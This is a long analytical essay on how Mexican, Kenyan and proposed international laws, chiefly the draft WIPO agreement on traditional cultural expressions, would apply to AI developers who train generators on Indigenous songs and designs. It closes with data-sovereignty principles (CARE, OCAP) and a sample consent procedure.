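Under Mexico's *Ley Federal de Protección del Patrimonio Cultural* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2022), Indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities collectively own their cultural heritage, and outsiders may not use it without free, prior and informed consent. Heritage includes every element that gives a community its identity and that others perceive as characteristic of it. The bright animals and plants that Otomí women embroider in Tenango de Doria, Hidalgo, would almost certainly qualify.

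If a company copied photographs of this embroidery in Mexico to train an image generator, it would probably break the law. Reproducing heritage without permission is an infringement, and so is exploiting it for one's own benefit. Unlike European law, the Mexican law has no exception for data mining. It also has none for news, teaching or criticism, so a newspaper that posts a photograph of an embroidered blouse may also infringe. A judge could apply exceptions from copyright law, which fills gaps in the heritage law.

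The law forbids imitation "even to the point of confusion", and repeats that phrase for civil claims, fines and crimes. The test suits AI-generated pictures well. A picture that copies no existing embroidery probably infringes if buyers would take it for Otomí work, but a logo that only borrows the colours probably doesn't. The law also expressly rejects "inspired by" the community as an excuse for claiming authorship of a very similar design. This would close a gap in consumer law, which doesn't cover honestly labelled imitations.

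An AI generator that reproduces a particular embroidery falls under the same ban on copying. Prosecutors can seek three to ten years in prison if the copying is for profit and on an industrial scale. Spreading material that a community has declared off limits carries a prison sentence of two to eight years, even without a profit motive. That provision could protect a sacred design, but developers can't easily comply unless they can find out which designs are off limits, and publishing a list might spread the designs it is meant to protect.

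The law covers false claims of origin less clearly. It punishes people who pose as the owner or creator of a community's heritage, or as holders of its collective rights. A shop that sells AI-generated prints as "made by Otomí women" does neither, so the community would have to rely on the ban on imitation or complain that the prints harm its dignity. If the prints looked nothing like Otomí work, ordinary consumer law might work better.

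Licensing would be difficult. A contract that lets an outsider use collective heritage is void if only one member of the community signs it, so a developer couldn't rely on an artist's signature as the Reserve Bank of Australia did with the Morning Star Pole. If several communities own an element and can't agree, no outsider may use it. Licences last at most five years, though the parties can renew them. Developers replace most commercial models sooner than that, but they might use an old model's output to train the next one, which the law doesn't address.

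### When the developer is abroad

These laws apply within their own country's borders. If a company copies images of Otomí embroidery onto servers in Texas, Mexico's law probably doesn't cover the copying. The law also does little about copying done before it took effect in January 2022, and developers had already gathered some large training sets by then. A community has a better argument when the company offers an image generator trained on those copies to people in Mexico, because the imitation then appears there.

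Mexico's copyright institute, INDAUTOR, hears complaints against companies incorporated in other countries and can send notice to wherever the unauthorised use takes place. If the company can't show that its conduct was lawful, the institute can order it to withdraw goods from sale or material from electronic media, and the community needn't post a bond. Fines for misappropriation can reach 50,000 units of account, or about 5.9 million pesos (a little over US$300,000) at the 2026 rate. But American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines. They are more willing to enforce an award of damages, provided the foreign court had a proper basis for hearing the case.

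The criminal provisions of Kenya's act apply abroad only to citizens and permanent residents. The act also punishes people who import articles made in breach of it, but it is doubtful whether downloading a model counts as importing an article. A civil claim looks more promising, since holders may sue "any person". In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to sue Meta in Nairobi, rejecting the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. That case was an employment dispute over work done in Kenya, so it is only a partial precedent for a claim about training a model in California.

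In practice, enforcement depends mostly on a company's local presence. A clothing brand has shops, a subsidiary and stock that officials can seize, whereas an AI developer may have only a website. It is often easier to sue a local business that sells the output, such as a printing company in Mexico City with a warehouse of generated embroidery patterns. The lawsuit could stop those sales but wouldn't change the model.

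Kenya's act can cover a foreign community's traditions only under a reciprocal arrangement with that community's country. A Māori tribe therefore can't use it against a company in Nairobi unless Kenya has such an arrangement with New Zealand.

### Apologies, but few judgments

Lucio Espino (2025), in *La ineficacia procedimental en la protección del patrimonio cultural*, finds that nobody has successfully brought an infringement procedure under Mexico's law since its creation in 2022. Lucio Espino attributes this mainly to problems with standing. The law lets communities complain, but their proof that they are the right claimant is fragile, and a company with good lawyers can attack it on appeal. A constitutional amendment of September 2024 may help because it recognises Indigenous communities as legal persons with their own assets, though they would still need to show that a particular design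 is theirs.

In February 2022, Mexico's human rights commission asked the Supreme Court to strike down the entire law, and in particular the crime of spreading closed material (CNDH, *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad*, 2022). The court listed the case for 30 November 2023, but Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Sesión pública ordinaria del Pleno* (2023) appears to mark it as withdrawn from that day's agenda.

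Mexico has had more success in obtaining apologies. In August 2025, the designer Willy Chavarría and Adidas presented the "Oaxaca Slip-On", a shoe based on the *huaraches* (woven leather sandals) of the Zapotec town of Villa Hidalgo Yalálag. The governor of Oaxaca, the federal culture ministry and President Claudia Sheinbaum objected. Adidas apologised in writing, and its executives then travelled to the town to apologise in person, according to the German broadcaster DW.

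Proceso's *Zapotec Community in Oaxaca Strengthens Defense of its Cultural Heritage* (2026) reports that the apology acknowledged the source of the design and was read out in Spanish and Zapotec. It also reports that Adidas has joined the town's heritage projects. Builders are working on what looks like a sports complex, but nobody has confirmed that Adidas is paying for it. The parties have not published a sum, and the agreement on repairing the damage is known only unofficially.

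The threat of prosecution may have encouraged Adidas to settle, though other companies have backed down without it. Isabel Marant apologised for a different Mexican design in November 2020, more than a year before the law existed. In 2019, Nike cancelled a shoe with a mola pattern after the Guna protested. Panama's law was already in force, but no court had ordered Nike to act. Each case involved a famous brand, a product that anyone could compare with the original and a community that spoke up quickly. An anonymous seller of AI-generated prints has no reputation to protect, and an AI developer can blame its users.

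Godoy (2026), in *Imitación y despojo lesionan a pueblos indígenas latinoamericanos*, counts at least 13 cases since 2017 in which fashion companies misappropriated patterns from Mexico, Colombia or Panama. The count covers only disputes that caused public protest, so it is surely a small part of the total. Godoy also found 68 Mexican trade mark records containing the word "otomí", 26 of them still pending. The applicants included property, car and food companies, some of them foreign.

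The people the law protects may not know how to use it. Verónica Jiménez, a Tzotzil embroiderer in Chiapas whose cooperative has 72 members, told Godoy that they lacked information and didn't know whom to approach. INDAUTOR must correct defects in a community's complaint, and Mexico's institute for Indigenous peoples must provide technical help, but this support is little use to a cooperative that doesn't know about it.

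The other special laws have even less of a public record. There seem to be no widely reported awards of damages against a foreign company under Kenya's act or the national laws that follow the Swakopmund Protocol. That may partly reflect poor reporting, since disputes that end in a county office or a village meeting are rarely recorded in databases.

### Reform by December 2026

Australia promised a special law for traditional culture in its national cultural policy of January 2023. A few months earlier, the Productivity Commission had recommended that traditional owners be able to take legal action over unauthorised use of their cultural assets in art and crafts. Australia had not enacted the law by November 2026. If the government follows the commission's recommendation closely, the law may not help a choir, because the commission's inquiry covered only visual arts and crafts.

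New Zealand has had a more detailed proposal since 2011, when the Waitangi Tribunal reported on Wai 262, a claim Māori lodged in 1991. The Tribunal investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown. Its report distinguished *taonga* works, which have living guardians and ancestral connections, from works that are recognisably Māori but lack these ties. An expert commission would hear objections to offensive use of either kind of work. Commercial users of a *taonga* work would also have to consult its guardians and, in some cases, get their consent.

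Under this scheme, guardians could object if a generator sold copies of a particular ancestral carving. They could do much less about a new pattern in a generally Māori style unless it was offensive. This seems a sensible compromise, since it gives guardians control over the works that matter most to them without letting anyone own koru spirals in general. The scheme would disappoint artists who fear many cheap but inoffensive imitations.

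The government set up the Te Pae Tawhiti programme in 2019 to respond to the report, but New Zealand still has no general law of this kind. Tuffery Huria accepts that intellectual property rights can protect some aspects of *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge), but argues that this knowledge needs other structures to flourish.

In Mexico, lawmakers have been considering a general law on Indigenous rights that would create a catalogue and certify crafts. In *Colonialismos y omisiones en la propuesta de la Ley Indígena*, Cabello (2026) reports that experts see omissions and traces of colonial thinking in the proposal. Certification could help buyers avoid AI-generated imitations, but it wouldn't make complaints to INDAUTOR any easier to win.

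None of the six laws in the table mentions AI. Bills that do mention it tend to protect traditional culture only through copyright. For example, the AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 would make developers pay for training on protected works, but the money would go to holders of copyright and related rights.

In February 2023, the African Union adopted an intellectual property protocol for the African Continental Free Trade Area, which leaves the detailed rules on traditional culture to an annex. Open AIR (2026), a research network on African innovation, notes that the annex covers traditional knowledge and cultural expressions together. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to take effect. It could eventually make it easier for a Kenyan community to act against a company in Lagos, but it would not cover a developer in California.

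## The draft WIPO agreement on traditional cultural expressions

Kenya's and Mexico's laws have much less force abroad, where most large AI developers are based. An international agreement could help, and governments have been working towards one for half a century. In 1976, WIPO and UNESCO published a model copyright law with provisions on folklore, which countries could choose to adopt. WIPO's members set up the committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore in 2000. It first met in spring 2001, according to a list of its sessions by KEI (2025), a non-profit that works on intellectual property policy. The committee went on to negotiate three texts, one for each subject. Muñoz Tellez (2022), in *A Breakthrough in Negotiations on Intellectual Property, Protection of Genetic Resources*, describes how members decided in June 2022 to hold a conference on a treaty covering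 only genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them, which left songs, dances and designs for later.

Governments adopted that treaty on 24 May 2024, unanimously according to Open AIR (2026), although the United States had voiced concerns. It deals only with patents. If an invention depends on a plant or another genetic resource, the patent applicant must disclose where the resource came from, or which community supplied the traditional knowledge about it, such as Thai healers' use of the plao-noi plant to treat ulcers. The treaty needs 15 ratifications or accessions to take effect and had four by July 2026, including Albania's. It can't help a choir, because releasing a song or training a music generator doesn't require a patent. Another WIPO treaty, adopted in Riyadh in November 2024, lets countries ask applicants for registered designs about relevant traditional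 cultural expressions. This might affect someone trying to register an AI-generated *mola* pattern, but not someone who sells the pattern without registering it.

### What counts as using a tradition

Governments began both of their 2026 sessions with a draft on traditional cultural expressions that dates from June 2025 and doesn't mention AI. Most of its articles have several competing versions, some proposed by governments and others written by facilitators, who try to turn the proposals into a compromise. How the agreement would affect AI developers depends almost entirely on which versions end up in the final text.

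Even the subject matter of WIPO's draft is in brackets. A footnote to Article 1 lists rhythms among the musical forms that count as traditional cultural expressions, and words and names among the verbal forms. Copyright mostly leaves these free for anyone to use. If the footnote stays, a community could complain about a generated track that puts a new tune over its ceremonial drum pattern, and the Ngunnawal could at least argue that ChatGPT used their expressions when it named two goannas Buru and Yarra.

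Article 1 also has two definitions of "use". The narrower one covers making or selling a product in which an expression "is included", which would reopen the disagreement between the Munich and London courts over whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. But it also covers research and development for commercial purposes, which fits training a commercial music generator. The facilitators' wider definition covers products "developed or obtained on the basis of" an expression, so a community wouldn't have to show that the weights store its song. It also covers non-commercial research, so a university training a speech model on old stories could need the same permissions as a company like Suno.

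Both definitions distinguish products from processes, as patent law does, and they fit music awkwardly. They were probably written with plant medicines in mind.

The phrase "publicly available" could cause more trouble, because AI developers generally use it for anything they can download, while the draft contains two other definitions. Under the first, an expression is publicly available once it has lost its distinctive association with any Indigenous community and become "generic or stock knowledge". Under the second, it is publicly available if people use it outside the practices of the community it came from. A lullaby that a people still sings at home and that foreign choirs also perform meets the second definition but not the first.

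The choice matters because one version of Article 5, on the scope of protection, has a middle tier for publicly available expressions that communities still keep. Few expressions that a community still keeps can have lost their association with it, so the lost-association test would leave this tier almost empty. The lullaby could then drop into the weakest tier because people still know whose it is, which the drafters can't have intended.

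Article 3 sets the conditions for protection. In the facilitators' version, a community must hold the expression collectively, the expression must be linked to the community's identity, and people must pass it on within or between generations. A song generated in a traditional style meets none of these conditions at first, so a community has to base its claim on the traditional songs it draws on. The generated song might eventually qualify if villagers sang it at weddings for years. An alternative version also requires the expression to be "distinctively associated" with the community, which could hurt neighbouring peoples whose singing is similar, such as the Maasai and Samburu.

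Another disputed clause would let each country add its own conditions. After the March session, Fisher, who chairs the committee, asked governments for examples of why they would need this. A country with a large AI industry might, for instance, exclude any song that is already on a commercial recording.

### One music model under four versions of Article 5

Governments disagree most about what protection should consist of. A rights-based approach gives tradition-holders enforceable rights, such as a right to refuse a use or to receive a share of the money. A measures-based approach obliges governments to act but lets them choose how, whether through new rights, rules on unfair competition or model contracts. A tiered approach gives stronger protection to expressions that their communities guard more closely, and can use either rights or measures. Fisher reports that many participants in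 March saw rights and measures as compatible, since a country sometimes recognises a right through a measure.

An invented case shows how much the versions differ. A company buys 300 albums of songs from a living tradition and trains a music generator on them. The generator then produces thousands of new songs in the same style, none of which repeats a known song. Almost all the songs on the albums are wedding songs that anyone may sing, but one is a sacred funeral song that only certain families may hear. A record label published it in 1978 without asking those families.

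| Version of Article 5 | Approach | What the community gets for the wedding songs | What it gets for the funeral song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facilitators' text | Rights in two tiers | A share of benefits, credit and respectful use, but no veto | All of these and a veto |
| Alternative 1 | Measures that each country chooses | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Alternative 2 | Measures in three tiers | Official encouragement to credit it and negotiate with it | A veto, if a published song can still qualify as sacred |
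| Alternative 3 | Mostly voluntary measures | Voluntary codes at most | Voluntary codes at most |

The facilitators' text classifies songs by customary law rather than by how many outsiders have heard them, so the label's album doesn't weaken the families' claim to the funeral song. The company would have to get permission or leave that song out. It could use the wedding songs without permission but would owe the community credit and a fair share of the gains. Alternative X, a near-copy of this text, gives the same result.

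The facilitators' text gives a community no right over style itself. The company owes something because it used real songs to build the model, and the new songs matter as part of what it gained from that use. A community would therefore still need evidence of what the training set contained. If another developer produced the same style by training a model only on outsiders' imitations, the outcome would depend on whether a court thought that developer had used the tradition at all.

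The facilitators' text is also unclear about consent. Countries would have to provide a procedure for communities that believe someone is using their expressions, including unrestricted songs, without free, prior and informed consent. But the text gives communities no right to refuse the use of unrestricted songs. A community could argue that the procedure implies such a right, and a developer would certainly disagree. Alternative X would settle the matter in the developer's favour by replacing the words about consent with "in violation of their rights".

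Alternative 1 lets each country choose one or more measures, which may include exclusive rights. It excludes expressions that are widely known or used outside the community, or that are in the public domain. The wedding songs are probably excluded on both grounds. The public-domain exclusion is the more drastic because copyright has expired on most old traditional songs or never covered them. Unless governments give "public domain" a special meaning, the agreement would leave out most of what it is supposed to protect.

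Under Alternative 2, countries would have to let the community authorise or deny the use of sacred, secret or closely held expressions, although this clause is in brackets. The funeral song qualifies if "sacred" remains a separate ground. If negotiators delete that word, the company could point out that a song on sale since 1978 is neither secret nor closely held. For the wedding songs, governments would only have to encourage users to name the community and try to reach an agreement with it, and a company could ignore this without breaking any rule.

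However, Alternative 2 addresses false claims of origin more clearly than the facilitators' text does. It would have countries protect sacred and closely held expressions against false or misleading uses that suggest a community's endorsement or involvement. The facilitators' text has only a general right "of attribution", and a court would have to decide whether this includes a right to object to a false credit. Alternative 2 is therefore more likely to apply to a seller who puts the name Wandjina on generated prints. It might not cover the Facebook pages, because the rule applies to goods and services.

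Alternative 3 asks governments to "consider" measures and to promote model contracts, voluntary codes and public awareness. It also asks them to explore whether holders of secret expressions need more control, but this would not help with the funeral song, which stopped being secret in 1978. Measures that conflict with the existing intellectual property system or duplicate it are ruled out. The community would have roughly the same protection as it has now, plus a code of conduct that the company could decline to sign.

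### Exceptions for inspiration and for what copyright allows

Even the strongest version of Article 5 could achieve little if governments combined it with the widest exceptions in Article 7. The facilitators' cautious version of Article 7 permits exceptions that don't "unreasonably prejudice" the community's legitimate interests, and a choir could argue that thousands of cheap imitations do prejudice them unreasonably.

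Two other versions contain a much broader rule, that the agreement may not prohibit any act that national law would permit for a copyright work. Whether AI training is allowed would then vary by country, as it does under copyright. The company in the example could rely on fair use in the United States if courts keep ruling as they did in *Bartz*. It could rely on the data mining exception in the European Union, but would have neither defense in Australia.

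Copyright law in nearly every country lets anyone imitate the style of a protected song, so under this rule the agreement couldn't prohibit imitating the style of a traditional one. The rule would therefore remove any protection the draft might offer against new songs that imitate a traditional style without copying a particular work.

A community could reasonably reply that the rule only stops the agreement from *prohibiting* acts. The facilitators' text doesn't prohibit the use of unrestricted songs, but provides for credit and a share of the gains. A court could hold that these duties apply even when the use itself is allowed. The company would answer that if copyright makes a use free, users should not have to pay for it under another name. Governments would be wise to settle this, and a single sentence would be enough.

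Another exception covers works "inspired by, based on or borrowed from" traditional expressions. One version applies to "literary, artistic, or creative works", without mentioning an author or originality, and a developer could plausibly argue that it covers any generated song. If governments choose the version with the bracketed words "of authorship", the status of a generated song will depend on national law, because the draft doesn't define authorship. In March 2025, a US appeals court held in *Thaler v Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The Beijing Internet Court had reached the opposite result on somewhat different facts in November 2023, when it protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion because the user had put enough choices into the prompts and settings. Britain's 1988 copyright act treated the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its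 author.

A song generated from a one-line prompt would therefore probably fall outside the exception in the United States but might fall within it in the United Kingdom. A producer who spent a week rearranging the same song and adding a human singer would have a good case for the exception in all three countries. That seems about right for separating musicians from machines, but large-scale sellers could easily qualify for the exception by paying someone to make a few changes to each track.

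None of these arguments excuses the training itself. The exception covers "the creation" of a new work, but the company copied the albums before anyone typed a prompt. The company would argue that training is a necessary step in creating every song the model produces. On that reading, the exception would also cover copying the funeral song. One paragraph of the draft prevents this by excluding the expressions described in Article 5.1, which in Alternative 2 are the sacred and closely held ones, but the next paragraph repeats the exception without that limit.

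Three smaller exceptions also suit AI developers well:

- Some governments would permit the use of expressions obtained from sources other than the community. A developer that licensed recordings from an archive could rely on this even if the archive never asked the singers.
- A similar clause would permit the use of expressions known outside the community. In some wordings, outsiders must have learned of them lawfully.
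- Users would be exempt if they had no reasonable grounds to know that an expression was protected. This makes sense for a wedding DJ, but it would reward a company for not finding out what was in its own training set.

### Models already on the market, and claims from abroad

Under Article 11, the agreement would cover every expression, however old, that meets its conditions on the day the agreement takes effect. Negotiators disagree about uses that began before then. One option would protect rights that third parties have already acquired under national law. An AI developer could invoke this for its licences with record labels, and perhaps for its rights in the model itself. Under another option, users would either have to bring continuing acts into line with the agreement within a reasonable period or be allowed to carry on indefinitely.

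Selling access to a trained model is an act that continues after training ends. If continuing acts had to comply with the agreement, the company in the example would have to start crediting and paying for the wedding songs. It would also have to address its use of the funeral song, for example by blocking outputs that resemble it or retraining the model without it. Retraining is expensive, and a filter can't remove what the model has learned. If continuing acts were exempt, the company could keep selling access to the old model indefinitely without complying. Developers would then have a good reason to train on everything they could find before the agreement took effect.

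The draft also leaves open whether a company commits a new act when it trains a new model on its old model's output. If it doesn't, one old training run could keep every later version outside the agreement.

A separate paragraph would let communities recover expressions of special significance that they no longer control. A museum could hand over the master tape of the funeral song. An AI developer could delete the recording from its servers, but it could not usefully give back the weights of a model trained on it.

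These rules matter more because a treaty on cultural expressions could be years from taking effect. The 2024 treaty received four of the 15 ratifications it needs in its first 26 months. At that rate, it would take effect in about mid-2032. If governments adopted a treaty on cultural expressions in 2027 with the same threshold and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect in about 2035. These are rough estimates because ratifications often come in bunches, but developers will have trained many models by then.

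Article 13 would require national treatment, under which a country gives foreign tradition-holders the same protection as its own. A Māori tribe could then rely on Kenya's law against a company in Nairobi without a special arrangement between the two governments. But the facilitators' version refers to "foreign beneficiaries in its territory", and a company could argue that a tribe living in New Zealand isn't in Kenya's territory. The rival version avoids that problem by requiring a country to treat foreign nationals "no less favourabl[y]" than it treats its own.

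National treatment entitles foreign communities only to the protection a country gives its own people. If the United States joined the agreement and adopted nothing beyond voluntary codes, Maasai singers could claim only the benefit of those codes in California. They would gain much more from a strong version of Article 5 that American law had to follow.

The draft also includes an option to omit Articles 8 to 11 and 13. This would remove the rules on old uses, foreign claimants and remedies. Communities would lose a proposal in Article 10 to let Indigenous Peoples enforce their rights without proving economic harm. That proposal would be particularly useful against AI developers, because hardly anyone has measured the sales that artists lose to generated work.

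If Article 11 were removed and the agreement were a treaty, the general law of treaties would still apply. Under that law, treaties normally don't apply to acts completed before they took effect, so the agreement would not cover past training. Lawyers could still dispute whether it covered a model that remained on sale.

### Why governments disagree

The governments pressing for an agreement argue, in Fisher's summary, that intellectual property systems often fail to recognise what groups hold collectively, so outsiders obtain rights they shouldn't have and communities struggle to benefit from their own culture. The African Group has long argued for binding rights to address this. Peru, a member of the Latin American and Caribbean group, told the March session that it remained committed to special protection and called for flexible and pragmatic talks on how to achieve it.

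The Indigenous Caucus, which brings together Indigenous representatives at the talks, argues that Indigenous Peoples' rights already exist and that governments should recognise them, along with the customary laws they come from. Namboodiri reports that the Tulalip Tribes, speaking for the caucus at the March meeting, said most intellectual property systems had developed without Indigenous Peoples' participation. A text that only asks governments to take suitable measures would not change that. The Brazilian Indigenous organisation INBRAPI told the same meeting that special protection without recognition of rights would lead to misappropriation.

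The United States opposes new exclusive rights. *WIPO's work on protecting cultural heritage* (2026), a bulletin from the US Patent and Trademark Office, gives the fullest account of its reasons. It argues that an outsider often can't tell that a song or pattern is protected, and that several groups may hold the same one. The proposed rights would last forever, unlike copyrights and patents. Applying them to material that people already use freely could also disrupt existing rights around the world. The United States would prefer each country to adapt the existing system to its own circumstances and teach more people to use it.

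The objection about outsiders is serious for a small business that prints fabric, but weaker for AI developers. Developers can't tell who owns the copyright in a recording by listening to it either, and the law doesn't usually excuse them for that. The objection about overlapping groups is stronger, since the draft has no rule for neighbouring groups that disagree.

The USPTO also points out that little is known about how special laws work in practice. Experience in Mexico and Kenya supports this, and the American proposal for a WIPO questionnaire would produce useful information. But these laws have achieved so little against foreign companies partly because they do not apply abroad. An international agreement is meant to solve that problem, so it would be unfair to require national laws to succeed before negotiating one.

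The European Union has called for a non-binding instrument based on flexible measures, and found many points in the texts not "sufficiently mature". A non-binding text has practical advantages, since countries could apply it without waiting for ratifications and adapt it to very different legal systems, but they could also ignore it. A recommendation might persuade a museum or a broadcaster to ask for consent, but a community could not enforce it against a developer that failed to ask.

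Fisher thinks governments can narrow the gap if the strongest measures on offer overlap more with the weakest rights. For AI, such a compromise might guarantee control of secret and sacred material and protection against false claims of origin, and let countries decide on payment for everything else. It would not help a choir whose complaint is that AI now performs its wedding songs for less money.

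In *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), a statement delivered in July, KEI suggests starting with a narrow agreement on sharing the benefits from genetic resources and associated knowledge disclosed in patent applications. KEI expects this to be easier than an agreement on cultural expressions, and it is probably right, but this order would delay protection for songs and designs a second time. KEI also asks for a report on how countries have implemented the 1976 model law. Such a report would help governments judge whether non-binding texts change anything.

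### The March and September 2026 sessions

Under its current mandate, for 2026 and 2027, the committee is to finalise an agreement "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)", so it doesn't have to produce a treaty. According to WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026), the first session under this mandate ran from 4 to 13 March. Delegates worked on who should benefit, what qualifies, what the agreement is for and how far protection should go. They carried the draft forward unchanged and left the American questionnaire for the next session.

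Much of the argument was about the timetable. Before negotiating the text, the committee held four information-sharing sessions, at which speakers described national and community experience. Germany, speaking for the mostly wealthy countries of Group B, said these had been very helpful to the negotiations. The European Union wanted at least two more days of them in September. South Africa replied for the African Group that the sessions had taken up the first three days and broken the mandate, under which such activities must not delay progress. The Latin American and Caribbean group proposed spreading them out between rounds of negotiation, which seems a sensible way to keep the evidence without taking time from the talks. China complained about the slow pace and warned against spending another 25 years on a new treaty.

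The voluntary fund for Indigenous representatives' travel was already empty for the May and June 2025 session, and WIPO's *IGC 51 Summary* records that it paid for nobody. In March 2026 the fund brought two people to Geneva, using money from the Australian government and donations collected at the previous session. WIPO pays for secretarial services for the Indigenous representatives from other funds. The caucus wants WIPO's regular budget to cover travel too, so that participation no longer depends on donations. Fisher, who wrote the questions governments are now trying to answer, is the committee's first Indigenous chair, according to Namboodiri.

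The session of 16 to 25 September made more progress. South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, reports that after a long standstill the committee agreed to changes to both drafts, including a new proposal for the wording on objectives. It credits this to growing agreement among the African, Asia-Pacific and Latin American groups and the Indigenous and local community representatives. It adds that, before WIPO's members meet in mid-2027, they still need to agree more closely on what the agreement would require countries to do. Agreement on objectives doesn't settle Article 5, and two of the main opponents, the United States and the European Union, are outside those groups.

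AI doesn't appear to be in the negotiated text. WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) for September has no item on AI, and South Centre's summary of the changes doesn't mention it. Fisher's notes on the March session mention AI only in a footnote, which states that it wasn't used to write them.

AI came up at a side event on traditional medicine that the World Health Organization (WHO) and KEI held on 22 September. WHO (2026) reports that the law professor Margo Bagley said AI could speed up the discovery of drugs based on traditional knowledge but also make it harder to trace what knowledge holders had contributed. The event was about medicine, but singers and weavers have the same difficulty with music and image generators.

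## Asking for consent and refusing it

A community can set conditions on the use of its traditions without waiting for a treaty. It can keep recordings on its own servers, write its own licence and refuse developers whose plans it dislikes. This gives it real control over recordings it has never shared, much less over those already online, and very little over what a model has already learned from them.

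### From Article 31 to data sovereignty

Demands for consent usually start from Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The article gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional cultural expressions, including designs, oral traditions and performing arts. States must take effective measures, together with Indigenous peoples, to protect that right.

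Article 11 of the declaration requires states to offer redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without "free, prior and informed consent". Article 31 doesn't contain that phrase, but its right of control would mean little if anyone could use a song before asking, so it is reasonable to read the two articles together. Both, however, place duties on states, not companies, and the University of Waikato's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) point out that the declaration creates no direct means of enforcement.

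Indigenous data sovereignty applies the same idea to data, including old field recordings. It holds that the people whose song is on a 1975 tape should govern its use, even if a researcher or an archive owns the copyright. Their claim also covers things that copyright doesn't protect, such as the fact that a certain family performs a certain song. It lasts as long as the data does, so a signature from 1975 doesn't settle how the tape can be used in 2026.

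### CARE and OCAP for a model developer

The two best-known statements of data sovereignty are OCAP and CARE. OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, a committee for a First Nations and Inuit health survey in Canada drew it up in 1998 as "OCA", and soon added the P because it was important that First Nations hold their own data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An international group drafted it in Botswana in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) sets it out in full. The group wanted to balance the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but don't address who holds power over it.

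Neither set of principles was written with generative AI in mind, so the last column of the table applies them by inference.

| Principle | What it calls for | What a model developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit (CARE) | Indigenous communities gain from any value made from their data | Give the community something it wants, such as a tool it can use or a share of income |
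| Authority to control (CARE) | Free, prior and informed consent, under the community's own rules | Ask before copying, and accept a refusal |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Public evidence of how the use helps the community; support for local skills | Report what people use the model for, and train local people to run it |
| Ethics (CARE) | The community's own view of harm counts, including harm from future uses | Let the community test the output before release, and keep the limits attached to the data |
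| Ownership (OCAP) | The community owns its information collectively | Treat one singer's signature as insufficient |
| Control (OCAP) | The community can direct every stage of a project | Let a community body decide on the choice of recordings, the testing and the release |
| Access (OCAP) | The community can see its information wherever it is held | Say which of its recordings are in the training set |
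| Possession (OCAP) | The community physically holds the data | Train on servers that the community controls |

Most commercial developers would fail on the principle of access alone, since they don't disclose what is in their training sets. Possession is the most practical of the eight principles because a community that holds the only copy of a recording can refuse a developer without going to court.

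OCAP belongs to First Nations specifically. The First Nations Information Governance Centre registered the name as a trade mark after finding that researchers were misrepresenting the principles. CARE is more general, but the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes it as a minimum standard, and a community's own rules take priority where they exist. The alliance also wants CARE applied to data collected before 2019, which would include nearly every old field tape. It notes some interest in using the principles outside Indigenous contexts, so an association of Romani musicians could reasonably borrow them.

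### A consent procedure

Suppose a developer wants 60 recordings from a village choir to build a model that generates backing vocals. A careful procedure might go like this:

1. The developer finds out who may decide about each group of songs. The choir may be able to agree for its wedding songs but not for one family's funeral song.
2. The developer explains what the model will produce, who will be able to use it, whether anyone can download its weights, and whether its output will train later models. It also plays samples from a similar model, because a written description won't tell the singers what they would hear.
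3. The two sides agree on limits. The choir might allow wedding songs only, and rule out adverts, imitation of any one singer's voice and transfer to another company.
4. They write the agreement in the choir's language as well as the developer's, and attach the conditions to each audio file. They also record what the choir refused.
5. They set a date to review the agreement, perhaps after a year, and decide in advance what the developer will do if the choir withdraws.

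Tuffery Huria suggests that a Māori protocol for AI should cover who, why, what, how, when and where. "Where" determines which country's courts could hear a dispute, but it is easy to overlook. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) want contributors to see the terms in their own vocabulary when they contribute. They also want systems to record refusals explicitly. Otherwise, the next engineer may see only that a recording is missing and look for another copy.

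The fifth step depends on a technical choice the developer makes before training. If the developer trains a general model on the choir's songs, nobody can cleanly remove them later. If the developer instead trains a separate add-on file, deleting that file removes everything learned from the songs, provided nobody else has a copy. A choir that might change its mind should therefore insist on an add-on.

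Good procedures take a long time. For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners on a list of terms for finding Indigenous knowledge in research documents. The research group had already collaborated with a local heritage society for over a decade. After a four-day workshop in January 2024, the partners revised the list from March 2024 to December 2025. A start-up that needs to release a music generator this spring won't wait that long, which is one reason developers prefer to take what is already online.

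### Opt-out, opt-in and consent for a purpose

Under an opt-out system, developers may use whatever they find unless someone objects. The oldest way to object is robots.txt, a text file that site owners have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Hutiri and colleagues compare it with nine other signals. Several newer signals can separate AI training from other uses, and one, TDMRep, can carry custom terms inside a song or picture file.

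These signals have three weaknesses for tradition-holders. The website's operator, often a university or a museum, sets them. Crawlers can also ignore them. Hutiri and colleagues report that researchers found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of captioned pictures, and that some crawlers identify themselves as other crawlers to get around restrictions. Finally, a signal protects only one copy. If a song is on 20 websites, and each site independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it out of a training set, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

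Under an opt-in system, a community's songs stay out of training data unless it agrees to include them. This is clearly better for tradition-holders, many of whom have never heard of robots.txt. But consent to training is hard to limit. Hutiri and colleagues observe that once a model has been trained on a back catalogue, its developer can train the next model on the first one's output and no longer needs the originals. If that happens, the community has agreed to uses that nobody described to it.

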